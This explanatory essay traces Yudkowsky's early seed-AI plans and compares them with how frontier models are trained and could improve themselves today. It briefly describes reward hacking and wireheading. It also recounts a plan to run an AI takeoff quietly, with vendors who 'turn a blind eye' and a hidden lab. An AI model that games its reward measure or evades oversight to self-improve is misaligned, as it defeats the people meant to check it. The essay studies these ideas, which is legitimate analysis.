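Later versions of Flare would have Aicore's reasoning built in. Copies of Aicore on computers around the world would then share rules of thumb through a "Planetary AI Pool". For example, a word processor that had learned to offer the date for each diary entry could share that with other copies. Yudkowsky worried that the AIs would collect all the easy gains in the first two days and then find nothing interesting. In the arithmetic of self-improvement, that would put the Pool's *k* below 1.

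The ninth stage was the self-optimizing compiler. Yudkowsky hoped that by then volunteers would have written modules that could translate any programming language into Flare, and Flare into machine code, the instructions that run on the chip. An AI with these modules could read every part of itself, if necessary by looking at its own program in memory, and so could optimize all of it. In Aicore Three, the eleventh stage, the modules would also learn to connect themselves to one another without human help. Even then, Yudkowsky expected only a very well optimized version of the existing program, perhaps with a few new tricks. He thought runaway self-improvement needed some creativity that these stages might not supply.

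Several of the other stages were optional. In one, which he called ubiquitous AI, people would program computers by describing what they wanted in ordinary language. He thought this might happen but doubted it would be good for the world.

The thirteenth stage, Elisson, was the seed AI. Its builders would explain everything to it, from the code to the reasoning behind the design, and give it the goal of thinking better, which meant representing, predicting and manipulating reality more successfully. If a version rewrote itself and showed flashes of real creativity, the team would quietly run it on the best hardware it could get. Yudkowsky expected it to pass quickly from well below human intelligence to well above it, and then to develop nanotechnology, probably within days. Tiny machines would spread unseen until there were enough of them to disable the world's nuclear weapons. He called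 this last stage Transcendence.

He gave estimates only for the early stages. He hoped to release an early Flare within six to twelve months of starting and to have an Aicore that "does something cool" in two or three years. He expected a substantial number of users after four years at the earliest. Everything else, including the self-optimizing compiler and Elisson, had to fit into the remaining six years. He called these figures wild guesses and thought it pointless to schedule the later stages in detail. The 2010 date therefore reflects when he thought nanotechnology would become dangerous, and is almost no guide to how long he thought a seed AI would take to build.

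### One arranged thought

Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, founded the Singularity Institute in July 2000, and the plan soon changed. Yudkowsky added a note to the front of the document, writing that much of it was now obsolete and that starting an AI industry might be unnecessary. The Institute no longer meant to develop the AI as open-source software, which anyone may read and change. Instead, a private team would build it in three stages. Yudkowsky changed the plan because he now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources, but he kept the old version as a fallback.

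This was a change of theory, since nobody had built any of the stages yet. It also removed a useful check, because the people building the AI would now judge for themselves whether it worked. Under the old plan, each product had to be worth using, so a lack of outside users would have revealed a bad idea.

*Milestones for GISAI*, which Yudkowsky posted to the SL4 mailing list on 5 August 2001, set milestones for building the AI described in the Institute's design document, *General Intelligence and Seed AI* (GISAI). The first was to get the parts of the mind working separately. The next was to get them all to work together to produce a single "choreographed" thought. The programmers would choose the thought in advance, work out which concepts it needed and how to arrange them, and then debug the machinery until it produced the thought. They could not write special code for that one thought,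 so the same machinery would have to be capable of others.

After that, the work split into three tracks, and the one for concepts (Yudkowsky called them symbols) was the most concrete. The programmers would hand-build "three billiard balls", then "three sets of four billiard balls", and then "three", "four" and "number". Next they would delete "three" and try to make the AI form it again, at first by arranging every step themselves. Then they would put the AI in a simulated world where the concept was obvious and useful, and see whether it formed the concept without help. The last milestone was for the AI to form "number" by itself, which he expected to be extremely difficult.

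On the second track, thoughts would begin as fixed templates with blanks to fill in, and grow until they were as flexible as grammatical sentences. On the third, one thought would learn to set off another, until the AI could produce real sequences of thoughts. He guessed that the AI could learn tic-tac-toe once it had real sequences, a few templates and some hand-built ideas of number. An ordinary program can play perfect tic-tac-toe in a few dozen lines, so the skill itself would have been modest, but teaching it to a mind that was not written for the game would have been impressive.

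He grouped all of this into three stages. In the first, the programmers would work toward general intelligence while the AI tinkered with itself unintelligently, as Lenat's Eurisko had. In the second, the AI would use its general intelligence to understand its own design and eventually rewrite itself in machine code. The third would be more like teaching than programming and bring the AI's skills up to human level. The three stages in his note to the old plan were presumably much the same.

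Yudkowsky defined a "hard takeoff" as the point where the AI starts improving itself without significant human help and does not stop until it is well past human intelligence. To avoid promising too much, one should assume that real human-style intelligence arrives only in the third stage, after a great deal of work. For safety, however, one should assume that a hard takeoff could begin in the first stage, so the AI's goals have to be right early. Yudkowsky claimed to know how to build many things that should be sufficient for a takeoff, though nothing he had built supported this claim. He did not know whether those things were necessary, so he could not rule out a takeoff without them.

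### Four scales

When the list returned to seed AI milestones in February 2002, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel described three kinds of self-modification. A human brain keeps its basic learning machinery and only learns better ways to use it. A second, imagined brain could add new chemical signals or change how its neurons conduct, and a third could rebuild itself molecule by molecule. Yudkowsky replied that the human kind was weak self-improvement, or ordinary learning, and that the other two were strong. He distinguished those two as deliberately changing the contents of one's mind and deliberately changing its source code. On this view, rewriting source code, which his 1999 definition of a seed AI requires, is the deepest of several forms of self-modification.

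In the 2002 paper, Yudkowsky replaced the single list of milestones with four separate scales. He thought a precise discussion of the path had to keep them apart, because an AI might start improving on its programmers' work long before its general intelligence matched theirs. He called the first scale "holonic" understanding, meaning a grasp of how small parts make up larger wholes, from lines of code up to a mind. He gave examples for only some of the steps, and the examples in italics are not his.

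| Scale | Step | What the AI can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of code | 1 | Rewrite code without changing its method | An optimizing compiler |
| | 2 | Change the method to suit a simple idea of what the code is for | Recognising that a stack (a pile of data, last in, first out) can be stored as a linked list or as an array |
| | 3 | Connect simple measures of useful thinking to particular methods, and so invent and test new ones in principle | Measuring how fast a concept comes to mind, *then altering the routine that fetches it* |
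| | 4 | Follow the whole chain from code to intelligence, and add something new to it | *Inventing a new way to form concepts and fitting it into the rest of its mind* |
| Continuity of self-improvement | 1 | Apply a fixed set of routines until they are used up | An optimizing compiler |
| | 2 | Find a little more with far more computing power, but only improvements of limited kinds | A classical search tree, *as in a chess program* |
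| | 3 | Always see more possible improvements, though only the programmers' work reveals new kinds | *Still working through small fixes when its programmers give it a better memory* |
| | 4 | Sometimes become clever enough, by its own changes, to see new kinds | *A better way of planning lets it spot a flaw in how it learns* |
| Human-driven against AI-driven work | 1 | Add nothing noticeable to what a programmer can do with an ordinary compiler | *Tidying instructions that a standard compiler would have tidied anyway* |
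| | 2 | Improve a handful of its components, without speeding up the project much | *Rewriting its memory routine, and rewriting it again after a major upgrade* |
| | 3 | Take over a significant part of the work, while nearly all progress still comes from the programmers' creativity | *Writing most of the routines for designs that its programmers thought of* |
| | 4 | Make the same kind of improvements as the programmers, who are better at it or have more time | *Proposing new designs that are usually second best* |
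| Overall intelligence | Tool-level | Do what programmers specify, or learn within a single subject | *A junk-mail filter* |
| | Prehuman | Show some mind-like behaviour, with some recognisable parts | A general kitchen robot might be a "prehuman chef", but a toaster oven is not |
| | Infrahuman | Think in basically the human way, but much less well | People who talk to it recognise a mind at the other end |

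Each scale that measures progress towards independence stops just short of it. The second scale ends with the AI occasionally opening up new possibilities by itself. Beyond that would be open-ended self-improvement, where each round of changes reveals enough to make the next round possible and the programmers are no longer needed. At the end of the third scale, the programmers are still a little ahead, and the obvious next steps are for the AI to match and then pass them. The fourth scale has no step for human-level intelligence or anything above it.

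Yudkowsky left these steps out on purpose. He wrote that they led into territory "generally considered taboo within the field of AI". Earlier researchers had wrongly claimed that their machines were close to human intelligence, and their successors had become reluctant to discuss the subject. By listing only the lower steps, he could offer a way to measure progress without asking readers to accept a view on how far it would go.

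He broke the taboo in the next part of the paper, arguing that an AI might stay below or above human intelligence for a long time but was unlikely to stay level with it. Evolution shows no sign of having reached a limit with humans, who are only the first species clever enough to study the question. It would be a remarkable coincidence if further improvement became impossible at exactly that point. So he may also have thought a human-level step was not worth including, since an AI would pass through it quickly.

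### Could an outsider have checked?

The scales include no numbers, and only the infrahuman step has anything like a test. An outsider could invent tests for some of the other steps, though.

The lowest steps of continuity of self-improvement are the easiest to check. If the programmers stop work and the AI, left running, soon has nothing left to change, it has only fixed routines. If it always finds a little more to change when somebody doubles its computing power, it is behaving like a search tree. The next step is harder to check because the AI must usually have improvements left to make when the programmers next upgrade it, so a program could pass under a team that upgraded it every week and fail under a slower team. The top step requires "genuine improvements" to smartness or creativity, and there was no agreed way to tell those from many small adjustments.

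On the code scale, an outsider could give the AI a program that stores a stack as a linked list and see whether it switches to an array where that would be faster. The third step is harder to test because it requires only a theoretical ability to invent new methods. Yudkowsky said the inventions need not be good, so almost no failure would show that the AI had not reached this step. The fourth step concerns the AI's idea of intelligence, which an outsider could judge only by examining the AI's internal workings.

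The natural way to tell human-driven work from AI-driven work is to take the AI away and measure how much the programmers slow down. That would show fairly well whether an AI had reached either of the first two steps. Counting how much code the AI writes would not show whether it had reached the third, because an AI at that step may do a large share of the work while the programmers supply nearly all the ideas. An outsider would have to decide where each important idea came from, and the programmers themselves might not agree.

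Asking people whether they recognise a mind in a program is easy but unreliable. In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a program by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, even though it mostly turned their own sentences into questions.

The 2001 milestones were more concrete than the epochs. Anyone could watch the programmers delete "three" and see whether it came back. But an outsider would need to read the code to check the choreographed thought, because a demonstration with a hidden shortcut would look the same. Yudkowsky offered the epochs as a vocabulary for discussing development and never claimed that they were tests.

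### What became of the plan

The Institute launched Flare in July 2001, with programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. KurzweilAI's *XML-based 'Flare' programming language project launched* (2001) quoted Yudkowsky as saying that current tools for AI were inadequate, and that Flare would let an AI examine and tinker with its own code. Singularity Institute's *Goals of Flare* (2001) went further, predicting that Flare would make it possible to solve problems that nobody could realistically solve in any other language.

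At that point the Singularity Institute was still working on the language's specification and hoped to write the first line of code in late August. The Flare Project listed a team of five on its home page, including Yudkowsky, and described a "current proposed design". No usable version seems to have appeared. A contributor to Tcler's Wiki, a site for users of a different programming language, wrote that Flare "never got any love from anyone, and then it died". The comment was a bystander's joke, but no evidence contradicts it.

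Yudkowsky had written in the August 2001 post that Flare was necessary for the AI, though he thought other things mattered more. The rest of the plan got no further. He ended the 2002 paper by saying he meant to try to build a mind as soon as the Institute found the funding. Nobody seems to have reported even the milestone of one choreographed thought, and no seed AI had been built by 2005 or by 2010.

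Meanwhile Yudkowsky had taken up a different problem, the AI's goals. A program that can rewrite all of itself can rewrite its goals, and a mistake in them could have larger effects as the program became more powerful. In *Creating Friendly AI*, published in June 2001, he ruled out any safeguard that depended on the AI being stupid or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could hold the AI back by force. So the AI would have to want to remain friendly.

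The programmers might have got the first version of the AI's goals wrong, so Yudkowsky wanted the AI to be able to correct them. He imagined a planet where people fight bitterly over which side of the road to drive on, though both factions want fewer accidents. If driving on the left turned out to be safer, an AI whose goal was fewer accidents would switch to the left once it learned this, while one whose rule was "drive on the right" would keep obeying it. He wanted the AI to be able to revise its deeper principles too. If a later researcher wrote a better book on friendliness, based on a completely different philosophy, an ideal Friendly AI would redesign itself to match.

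This standard is more demanding than Schmidhuber's. A Gödel machine adopts a new goal only if the new goal scores better by the old one, so an error in the original could last forever. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to pay attention to what its programmers had intended, including what they would want it to do if their definition of friendliness turned out to be wrong. But somebody has to write the code that recognises an intention, and the AI can rewrite that code too. About thirty pages of the book deal specifically with the goals of seed AIs. One danger they cover is wireheading, in which a program tampers with its own measure of success instead of doing what the measure was meant to reward.

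The Institute also began to "evangelize" Friendly AI to other people's AI projects, Yudkowsky says in an announcement carried by Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*. It still intended to build its own AI. In a recruitment essay from around 2005, he wrote that he had a deeper theory than the one in the 2002 paper, and that a few brilliant people might be able to put it into practice.

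He later disowned much of this period, asking readers on his personal website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Taken literally, this covers *The Plan to Singularity*, the GISAI milestones and *Creating Friendly AI*, but not the 2002 paper with its epochs.

Ben Garfinkel, who writes about AI risk, argued in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) that Yudkowsky's writing about his early years dwells on one mistake, planning an AI without seeing how hard and how important it would be to give it the right goals. Garfinkel found little acknowledgement of another, that Yudkowsky had greatly overrated his own insights into how to build AI at all. Garfinkel said that he had picked his examples to make a point and had not properly read either the design documents or the 2002 paper, so his verdict on them is weak. His case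 about Flare is much stronger, because the Institute made extraordinary claims for the language before writing any of it.

The missed dates are weaker evidence than they seem, because Yudkowsky wrote in the plan that 2010 was a deadline, not a forecast. But in a comic dialogue written many years later, he acknowledged that one of his forecasts had failed. In 1999 he had said that the most realistic date for a seed AI to transcend was 2020. One character in the dialogue calls the "teenaged futurist" who said this absurd for not giving a range of probabilities. Yudkowsky's own character replies that the young man had at least been wrong in a way he could notice.

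## What did the idea assume about how AI is made?

Yudkowsky's Institute never got far enough to find out whether a seed AI would work, but his plans show how he expected people to build one. Admirers and critics often attribute four assumptions to him: that progress in AI comes from insight, that software can keep improving without better hardware, that an AI is code it can read, and that building one takes little computing power and few experiments.

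In his writing from 1998 to 2002, he stated some of these assumptions outright and only implied others, in the sense that his plans would fail without them. He contradicted the assumption about computing power several times, although people now associate it closely with the idea.

### Progress comes from insight

Yudkowsky stated this in the 1999 plan. He thought hard work alone rarely produces a fundamental breakthrough and that "it takes either genius or a lucky experiment". He quoted John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field, as saying that AI needed "1.7 Einsteins, 2 Maxwells, 5 Faradays, and 0.3 Manhattan projects". Yudkowsky did not know how much of this was still needed, but hoped that another 0.3 Manhattan projects and "1.0 Drexlers" would be enough. Eric Drexler had popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, and Yudkowsky wanted to play the same role for AI.

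Yudkowsky did not expect one brilliant idea to be enough, though. Early in the 2002 paper, he attacked "physics envy", the hope of finding a single simple principle behind intelligence, as physicists find one equation behind many phenomena. Knowing that a bicycle is made of atoms does not tell anyone which atoms to use or where to put them, and he thought knowing that the brain is made of neurons was no more helpful. He expected a mind to need many specialised parts that depend on one another. In the plan he had already denied that AI was a matter of "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", and he guessed that the main talent behind Eurisko was a willingness to write every feature the program needed.

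All this fitted the programs of the time. An expert system, for example, was a collection of if-then rules that programmers had gathered from human specialists. A faster computer gave the same answers sooner, but better answers required somebody to think of better rules. Neural networks existed, but in his 2002 writing Yudkowsky treated them as useful standalone tools that people could train on any problem easy enough for the available computing power. He did not discuss there how hard a problem they might solve with a million times as much.

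Chess was the obvious exception, because IBM's Deep Blue had beaten the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 largely by examining an enormous number of positions. Yudkowsky took this seriously, and his plan included a fallback in case nanotechnology arrived before AI. His team would design a "brute-force" seed AI in advance and run it on the extremely powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. The program would rely on very wide searches because, he wrote, "brute force can make up for blind stupidity." He reckoned that Deep Blue had examined two billion moves a second to Kasparov's two, though IBM's own figure was about 200 million positions. He left open whether anyone could reach human intelligence this way, but thought it was worth trying.

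If building a mind takes only one more idea, whoever has that idea could quickly pull far ahead of everyone else. Outsiders would have little warning, because thinking leaves few traces. A mind with many parts should take more people and more time to build, so progress would be more gradual and easier to notice. But Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to organs, and a person can't live without a heart. If the parts of an AI depend on one another in the same way, it might do nothing impressive until the last of them was in place, so even his complicated design could produce a sudden change.

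### Software can improve without better hardware

Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, set out this claim in terms of power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the amount of computing available to the AI, and efficiency is how well the program turns that power into intelligence. He took power to be fixed or limited in the short term, because computers take months to get noticeably faster. But a more intelligent program can write better code for itself, which raises its efficiency and makes it more intelligent again.

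If each extra unit of intelligence raises the AI's efficiency by *a* units, and each unit of efficiency adds *b* units of intelligence, then an initial gain of 1 in intelligence leads to a further gain of *ab*, then (*ab*)², and so on. The product *ab* therefore corresponds to *k* in the reactor comparison. When *a* is close to zero, the AI is stuck at what Yudkowsky called a bottleneck. When *ab* reaches 1, the AI is at the "Transcend Point" and can keep improving without new hardware. Later, at the "Singularity Point", it can also increase its computing power, for example by designing better circuits. Yudkowsky was thus quite clear that an AI could improve a great deal through software alone.

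He added that the Transcend Point "almost certainly requires a basic minimum of power", though nobody knew how much. He thought raw computing power might affect the AI's progress as much as all the details of its architecture. An AI on too small a machine could sometimes get past a bottleneck by thinking for ten times as long, as if it had ten times the power, but this might not work if the architecture was the problem.

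People who wrote programs by hand had good reason to believe that better code could replace better hardware. To put a million names in alphabetical order, a simple program might compare every name with every other, which takes about 500 billion comparisons. A well-known alternative takes about 20 million, roughly 25,000 times fewer, and a programmer can work this out on paper without running either program. If most of an AI consisted of routines like the first, it could become much more efficient by rewriting them.

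This kind of improvement could be very sudden, because the AI could write a new routine and use it minutes later. It would also be local and hard to see, because the project wouldn't need to order more chips. But no program can become infinitely efficient, so the size of the improvement would depend on how wastefully the AI had been using its hardware.

### The AI is code that it can read

Yudkowsky stated this as a goal. Once AIs could translate between programming languages and machine code, he wrote in the plan, "There won't be any part of its own source code an AI can't understand". He did not think a program would have this ability automatically. He pointed out that ordinary AI could contain knowledge it had no way of learning and "subsystems that it can't understand or modify". These shortcuts made the early versions easier to build, but the programmers would have to remove them before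 the program could become a seed AI.

By 2002 Yudkowsky had a more complicated picture of what an AI would have to understand. He divided a mind into code, senses, concepts, thoughts and deliberation, with code as the lowest level. He thought a real AI would be more than a program, just as a person is more than a cell. It would learn many of its concepts from experience, and although programmers might write the routine that formed a concept, the concept itself would be stored data. So the top step on his scale for understanding code requires the AI to understand both its source code and its stored data. The idea also assumed that an AI could read what it had learned as easily as what its programmers had written, but he only implied this and never showed it.

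He also described a way for an AI to learn about itself without reading its code. He imagined an AI called Aisa that notices when it uses a rule of thumb and how well the rule works. It might then observe that giving one process more computing time leads to useful thoughts in certain situations, and start doing so deliberately. People learn about their own minds similarly. This would help Aisa manage its thinking, but it would still have to understand its underlying machinery to redesign it.

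The assumption was natural for anyone who knew Lisp, the main programming language of AI research for decades. A Lisp program is a list, and so is most of the data it works on, so a program can take apart and rebuild one of its own routines as easily as it can edit any other list. Eurisko kept its rules of thumb in the same form as the ideas they worked on, so one rule could change another. In AI of this kind, a programmer could print out and read almost all of the program's knowledge.

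Yudkowsky also observed that about 750 megabytes of DNA is enough to specify a human, which suggests that the design of a mind need not be very long. But DNA contains only the starting design, not what a person learns afterwards, and an AI would have to store what it learns too.

If an AI could read all of itself, it could change any part and use the result at once. The whole process might happen inside one system, in one building. Its programmers could follow the process better than anyone else because they could read each change the AI made, at least until the changes became too numerous or too clever to follow. If the AI could read only its code and not what it had learned, it could make its learning routines faster but would have to repeat its learning to get the full benefit.

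### Little computing power and few experiments

In late 1998, Yudkowsky guessed that building a superhuman AI would cost at least about a billion dollars. Eugene Leitl, another participant in the mailing-list discussion, asked him how he would do it. Yudkowsky replied that the figure was pure intuition, based on how many programmers he thought it would take and for how long. He thought it made sense for the program to be "the largest and the most complex" because it would be the last one the human race needed to write.

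In June 1999, a member of the Extropians list asked Yudkowsky whether he had started building his seed AI. He answered that he needed three things: "massive hardware", open-source volunteers and a computing community that wanted to do it. He was worried about the hardware because he thought new software was no longer slow enough to make people buy faster computers, and that without those buyers Intel would not have the money to develop better chips. He hoped to solve this with what he called scalable software, which gets better as well as faster when it has more computing power. If word processors worked that way, ordinary customers would keep paying for the chips that his AI would eventually need.

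The plan from the same period has guesses about money. Yudkowsky warned that they might not even be the right order of magnitude.

| Approximate funding | What he expected it to pay for |
|---|---|
| $1,000 to $12,000 | Legal work to set up a non-profit, with no staff |
| $100,000 to $1 million | At least two full-time developers, one on Flare and himself on Aicore |
| $10 million | Development teams, writers and at least a minimal seed AI project |
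| $100 million to $1 billion or more | Full seed AI research, a small nanotechnology laboratory and possibly a supercomputer |

With the last of these, he thought the Institute "should definitely be able to make it". He also thought a couple of dozen people could probably do it with unlimited time, so the extra money was mostly for speed. Two programmers were unlikely to be enough. In the same document he called a true mind "simply too complex" for any single project with realistic funding. The July 2000 note reversed this by giving the job to one private team, but gave no estimate of how much less money or hardware the team would need.

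He allowed for three possibilities for running the finished AI, which meant he didn't have to say how much computing power a seed AI would need. The Institute might already have adequate hardware in its basement. It might have to rent some for a few days, at "a couple of million bucks". Or no adequate computer might exist yet, in which case the team would try the best one available, fail, go back to research, and try again when somebody built a better supercomputer.

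Three years later, Yudkowsky wrote that a person might have millions or hundreds of millions of times the processing power of a personal computer. He suggested that a project with an important result might attract enough money to give its AI "hundreds of times as much computing power". He also described recursive self-improvement as "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". These statements contradicted the claim that little compute would be enough, although he never ruled it out.

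Yudkowsky never stated that building an AI would take few experiments, but his budget implies it. The money goes to developers, writers, offices and research staff, and supercomputer time comes up only in connection with the seed AI itself. He seems to have assumed that people could design a mind on ordinary computers and then need a powerful one briefly, to run it. But in December 1999, during a discussion of IBM's planned Blue Gene supercomputer, he worried about what would happen "if we can't develop the seed architecture without the hardware". In that case, the research would need computing power as well, not just the finished program, and the plan has no budget for this.

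When programmers wrote AI by hand, it was reasonable to expect few large experiments. Testing whether a routine puts names in the correct order, for example, takes seconds. The main expense was the programmers' time. Yudkowsky also expected the AI's natural surroundings to be code. When his correspondent in the June 1999 exchange asked whether the AI would need a simulated world to live in, he replied that programs already inhabit the richest environment anyone has found. An AI that could practise on code would need neither a robot body nor a laboratory to learn programming.

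Any small group could build a seed AI in secret if it needed only a few computers, but if it needed a supercomputer, far fewer groups could try, and the machine's owner could notice. Yudkowsky saw this problem, and the ideal circumstances listed in his plan included "supercomputing vendors who either believe or turn a blind eye" when the time came to run the AI. He had already dropped the idea of running it on computers all over the Internet, largely because something so public would be a tempting target for regulation.

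He wanted the last stage to be quiet as well. He suggested that the Institute keep a small nanotechnology laboratory in its basement if it could afford one, because a newly superhuman AI might have trouble renting one without attracting attention. He thought a scanning tunnelling microscope, a DNA sequencer and a machine for making proteins might be enough equipment. The secrecy was therefore partly his own choice, and would have taken effort. Only this stage would have been hidden, since his first plan for building a seed AI involved thousands of volunteers and an entire industry, and would have been one of the most visible projects in computing.

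### The popular version

The *Seed AI* entry on LessWrong, which describes a minimal program that rewrites itself without human help, goes further on all four points. According to the entry, "the key for successful AI takeoff would lie in creating adequate starting conditions". If that is right, the builders need only the insight to choose those conditions, not a large staff, and computing power matters little.

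In the popular version, self-improvement produces the general intelligence, which reverses the order of events in the 2002 paper. The program would also "evolve", although Yudkowsky had proposed seed AI as an alternative to evolution. The popular version makes an intelligence explosion seem much closer, because one person could write a tiny starting program by accident, while Yudkowsky's version first requires an enormous programming project.

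Yudkowsky is partly responsible for the confusion. In the 1998 exchange with Leitl he called a seed AI "a quick kill", in contrast to slower ways of increasing intelligence, and the July 2000 note described a single team in place of an industry. In his 2008 debate with Hanson he predicted a local jump in ability that would take weeks or hours. People still sum this up as a brain in a box in a basement. Some readers who later scored the debate also faulted him for claiming that a mind able to learn would fit on modest hardware.

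A small team in a basement with modest hardware wouldn't necessarily write a minimal program. It might spend years writing a very complicated one, and the sudden gains in intelligence would start only when the program was finished. By 2013 Yudkowsky had come to see the main question as the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more intelligence an AI gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. That question applies only once somebody has built a capable AI. He changed his mind most on a separate question, which was how many people and how much hardware it takes to build one.

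## How is a frontier AI built today, and could it rewrite itself?

Yudkowsky expected people to write a seed AI, which could then open its own files and read how it worked. Companies instead train frontier models, the most capable AI systems of the day, on data, in stages that take months, using chips that other companies make. A programmer can read the code, but it is a small part of the finished model and contains almost none of the model's abilities.

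### How a company makes a model

The company first gathers trillions of words from web pages, books and public software, removes duplicates and low-quality text, and breaks the rest into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Meta published unusual detail about Llama 3.1, its largest model of 2024, which it trained on about 15 trillion tokens. A decision about which text to keep can matter as much as a change to the program, and developers usually test one by training a network on the altered data.

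In the next stage, pretraining, the network reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that might come next. The training program scores the guess by its loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the token that really did come next. A probability of 0.25 gives a loss of 1.39, and a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69. The program then works out how the loss would change if each weight were slightly larger, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

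new weight = old weight − *η* × (slope of the loss for that weight)

Here *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. Llama 3.1 has 405 billion weights, and Meta used about 31 million chip-hours to train it. On 16,000 chips, that comes to about eighty days.

A pretrained network can continue text, but it is not yet good at following instructions or finishing a job. Companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach it these skills. The model attempts a task, such as fixing a bug, many times, and a separate program scores each attempt, perhaps by running the software's tests. The training program then adjusts the weights to make attempts like the successful ones more likely. Turing's rewards and punishments worked on the same principle. The method needs an enormous number of tasks, and the scoring must be reliable because a model that stumbles on a loophole will learn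 to use it.

Engineers test the model on programming, mathematics and science throughout its development, and check whether it is dangerous or behaves badly. A change that helps with one kind of task can hurt another, so they need a wide range of tests to know whether a new version is better.

All this depends on chips. Nvidia and a few other companies design them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of them with machines from the Dutch company ASML. A new design takes years to reach a data centre. Training and research also compete for the same chips. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its most capable class of models for safety reasons, and the computing it used for reinforcement learning on that class fell by 59% in a week. Its other models used about 85% of the computing this freed.

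The largest AI companies employ thousands of people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers designing improvements, writing tests, building the infrastructure to try ideas at scale, catching bugs and unsafe behaviour during training, and adding successful ideas to the main training run. A failure at any of these steps can hold up the whole process.

### What a programmer could open

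The code that defines a network and trains it can be short. AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT does both in about 600 lines, and it can reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. A frontier company needs far more code, mostly to spread the work over thousands of chips and to recover when some fail. But the part that determines how the network learns is probably still short by comparison.

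Those 600 lines take up about 30 kilobytes. Llama 3.1's weights, at two bytes each, take up 810 gigabytes, more than twenty million times as much. In Yudkowsky's comparison with human DNA, the training program corresponds to the DNA, and the weights are closer to everything a person has learned.

The file of weights is a list of numbers, with no names and none of the explanatory comments that Flare was meant to hold. A single weight means little by itself because it contributes to many abilities, and each ability depends on many weights. Engineers can read the code that multiplies and adds the numbers, but that code is the same whether or not the network can write French.

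Researchers can partly work out what a network's weights do by studying its activity as it runs. They can find patterns of activity that correspond to particular subjects, and they have altered a language model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Finding the weights responsible for good research judgment and improving them by hand is much harder than changing one fact. The model has no advantage over its makers here, because it doesn't perceive its own weights while it works, just as people don't perceive their own neurons.

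Current models read code very well, so Yudkowsky's goal of an AI that understands all its own source code is closer than it was. But reaching it would not achieve what he wanted, because most of what a model can do is not in its source code.

### Three things it could rewrite

A model on its own only turns input into output. To make it useful, engineers surround it with a scaffold, ordinary code that gives it prompts and tools. The scaffold shows the model a task, runs the commands it writes, returns the results, and repeats until the job is finished. An AI today could rewrite its scaffold, its weights, or the training code for its successor.

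| What the AI changes | Time to test one change | What gets better |
|---|---|---|
| Its scaffold | Minutes to hours | The same AI, from its next task |
| Its own weights | Hours to weeks | The same AI, if the training damages nothing else |
| The training code | Minutes on a small network, weeks or months at full size | A successor |

**The scaffold** is the closest thing to the program Yudkowsky had in mind, since it is readable code that the AI can edit and use immediately. Several experimental systems already edit their own scaffolds. Testing a change is slower than it looks, because the same AI may succeed at a task once and fail the next time. If an AI succeeds at 60% of its tasks and a change raises this to 62%, it takes nearly 5,000 attempts with each version to be reasonably sure that the improvement is real. Many copies can make the attempts at the same time, so the main requirement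 is compute.

In this case the AI does become better at making improvements, but in the way a person does when given better tools. The model, which supplies the intelligence, has not changed. How far this can go depends on how much of the AI's ability comes from its tools. The same question divides people over whether human culture has improved its own improver.

A model's weights are too numerous and too hard to interpret for it to edit them one by one. It could instead do what its makers do, by choosing or writing training examples, training a copy of itself on them, and testing whether the copy is better. A short training run on a narrow subject might take hours, and a broad one weeks. The tests also have to cover the model's other abilities, because training on one subject can weaken performance on others.

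If this worked well, it would be the nearest thing to Yudkowsky's strong self-improvement, because the model would be choosing changes to itself. But the model would not need to understand itself any better than before. It would find out what works by trial and error, much as Turing expected an experimenter to do with child machines.

In July 2026 OpenAI advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later stages of training a smaller model, saving researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that OpenAI left this contribution out of its 81-page system card, the document in which a company reports a model's tests and risks.

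**The training code** is also readable, and AI has become extremely good at some kinds of work on it. Whenever Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. According to Anthropic's June 2026 report, *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Anthropic warns that the speed-up depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training.

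It also matters that the task was to make the code faster, which the AI can test in minutes by timing the program and checking that it still passes. A change meant to make the resulting model more intelligent takes much longer to test, because somebody has to train a model with it. Researchers try such changes on small networks first, but the results do not always hold for large ones.

In an experiment published in April 2026, Anthropic had agents (models that work on a task independently, using tools) research how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. The researchers measured the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a combined 800 hours of work and about $18,000 of compute. But their result did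 not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

When a model improves the training code, the benefit goes to its successor, not to the model itself, and only after the company has pretrained the successor, put it through reinforcement learning and tested it. This is Good's version of the loop, and the wait slows it much as delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor. If each generation took six months and its improvements were twice as large as the last generation's, the process would be explosive in the mathematical sense, but anyone watching would have months between steps.

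### How much of the work AI does

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), the report of a workshop on automating AI research, described AI systems as increasingly integral to research at the leading companies. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published figures for their own models' share of the work, but these are hard to compare because the companies count different things.

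Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its main body of software in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The company counted only merged lines that it could trace to Claude in its records. Its leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code.

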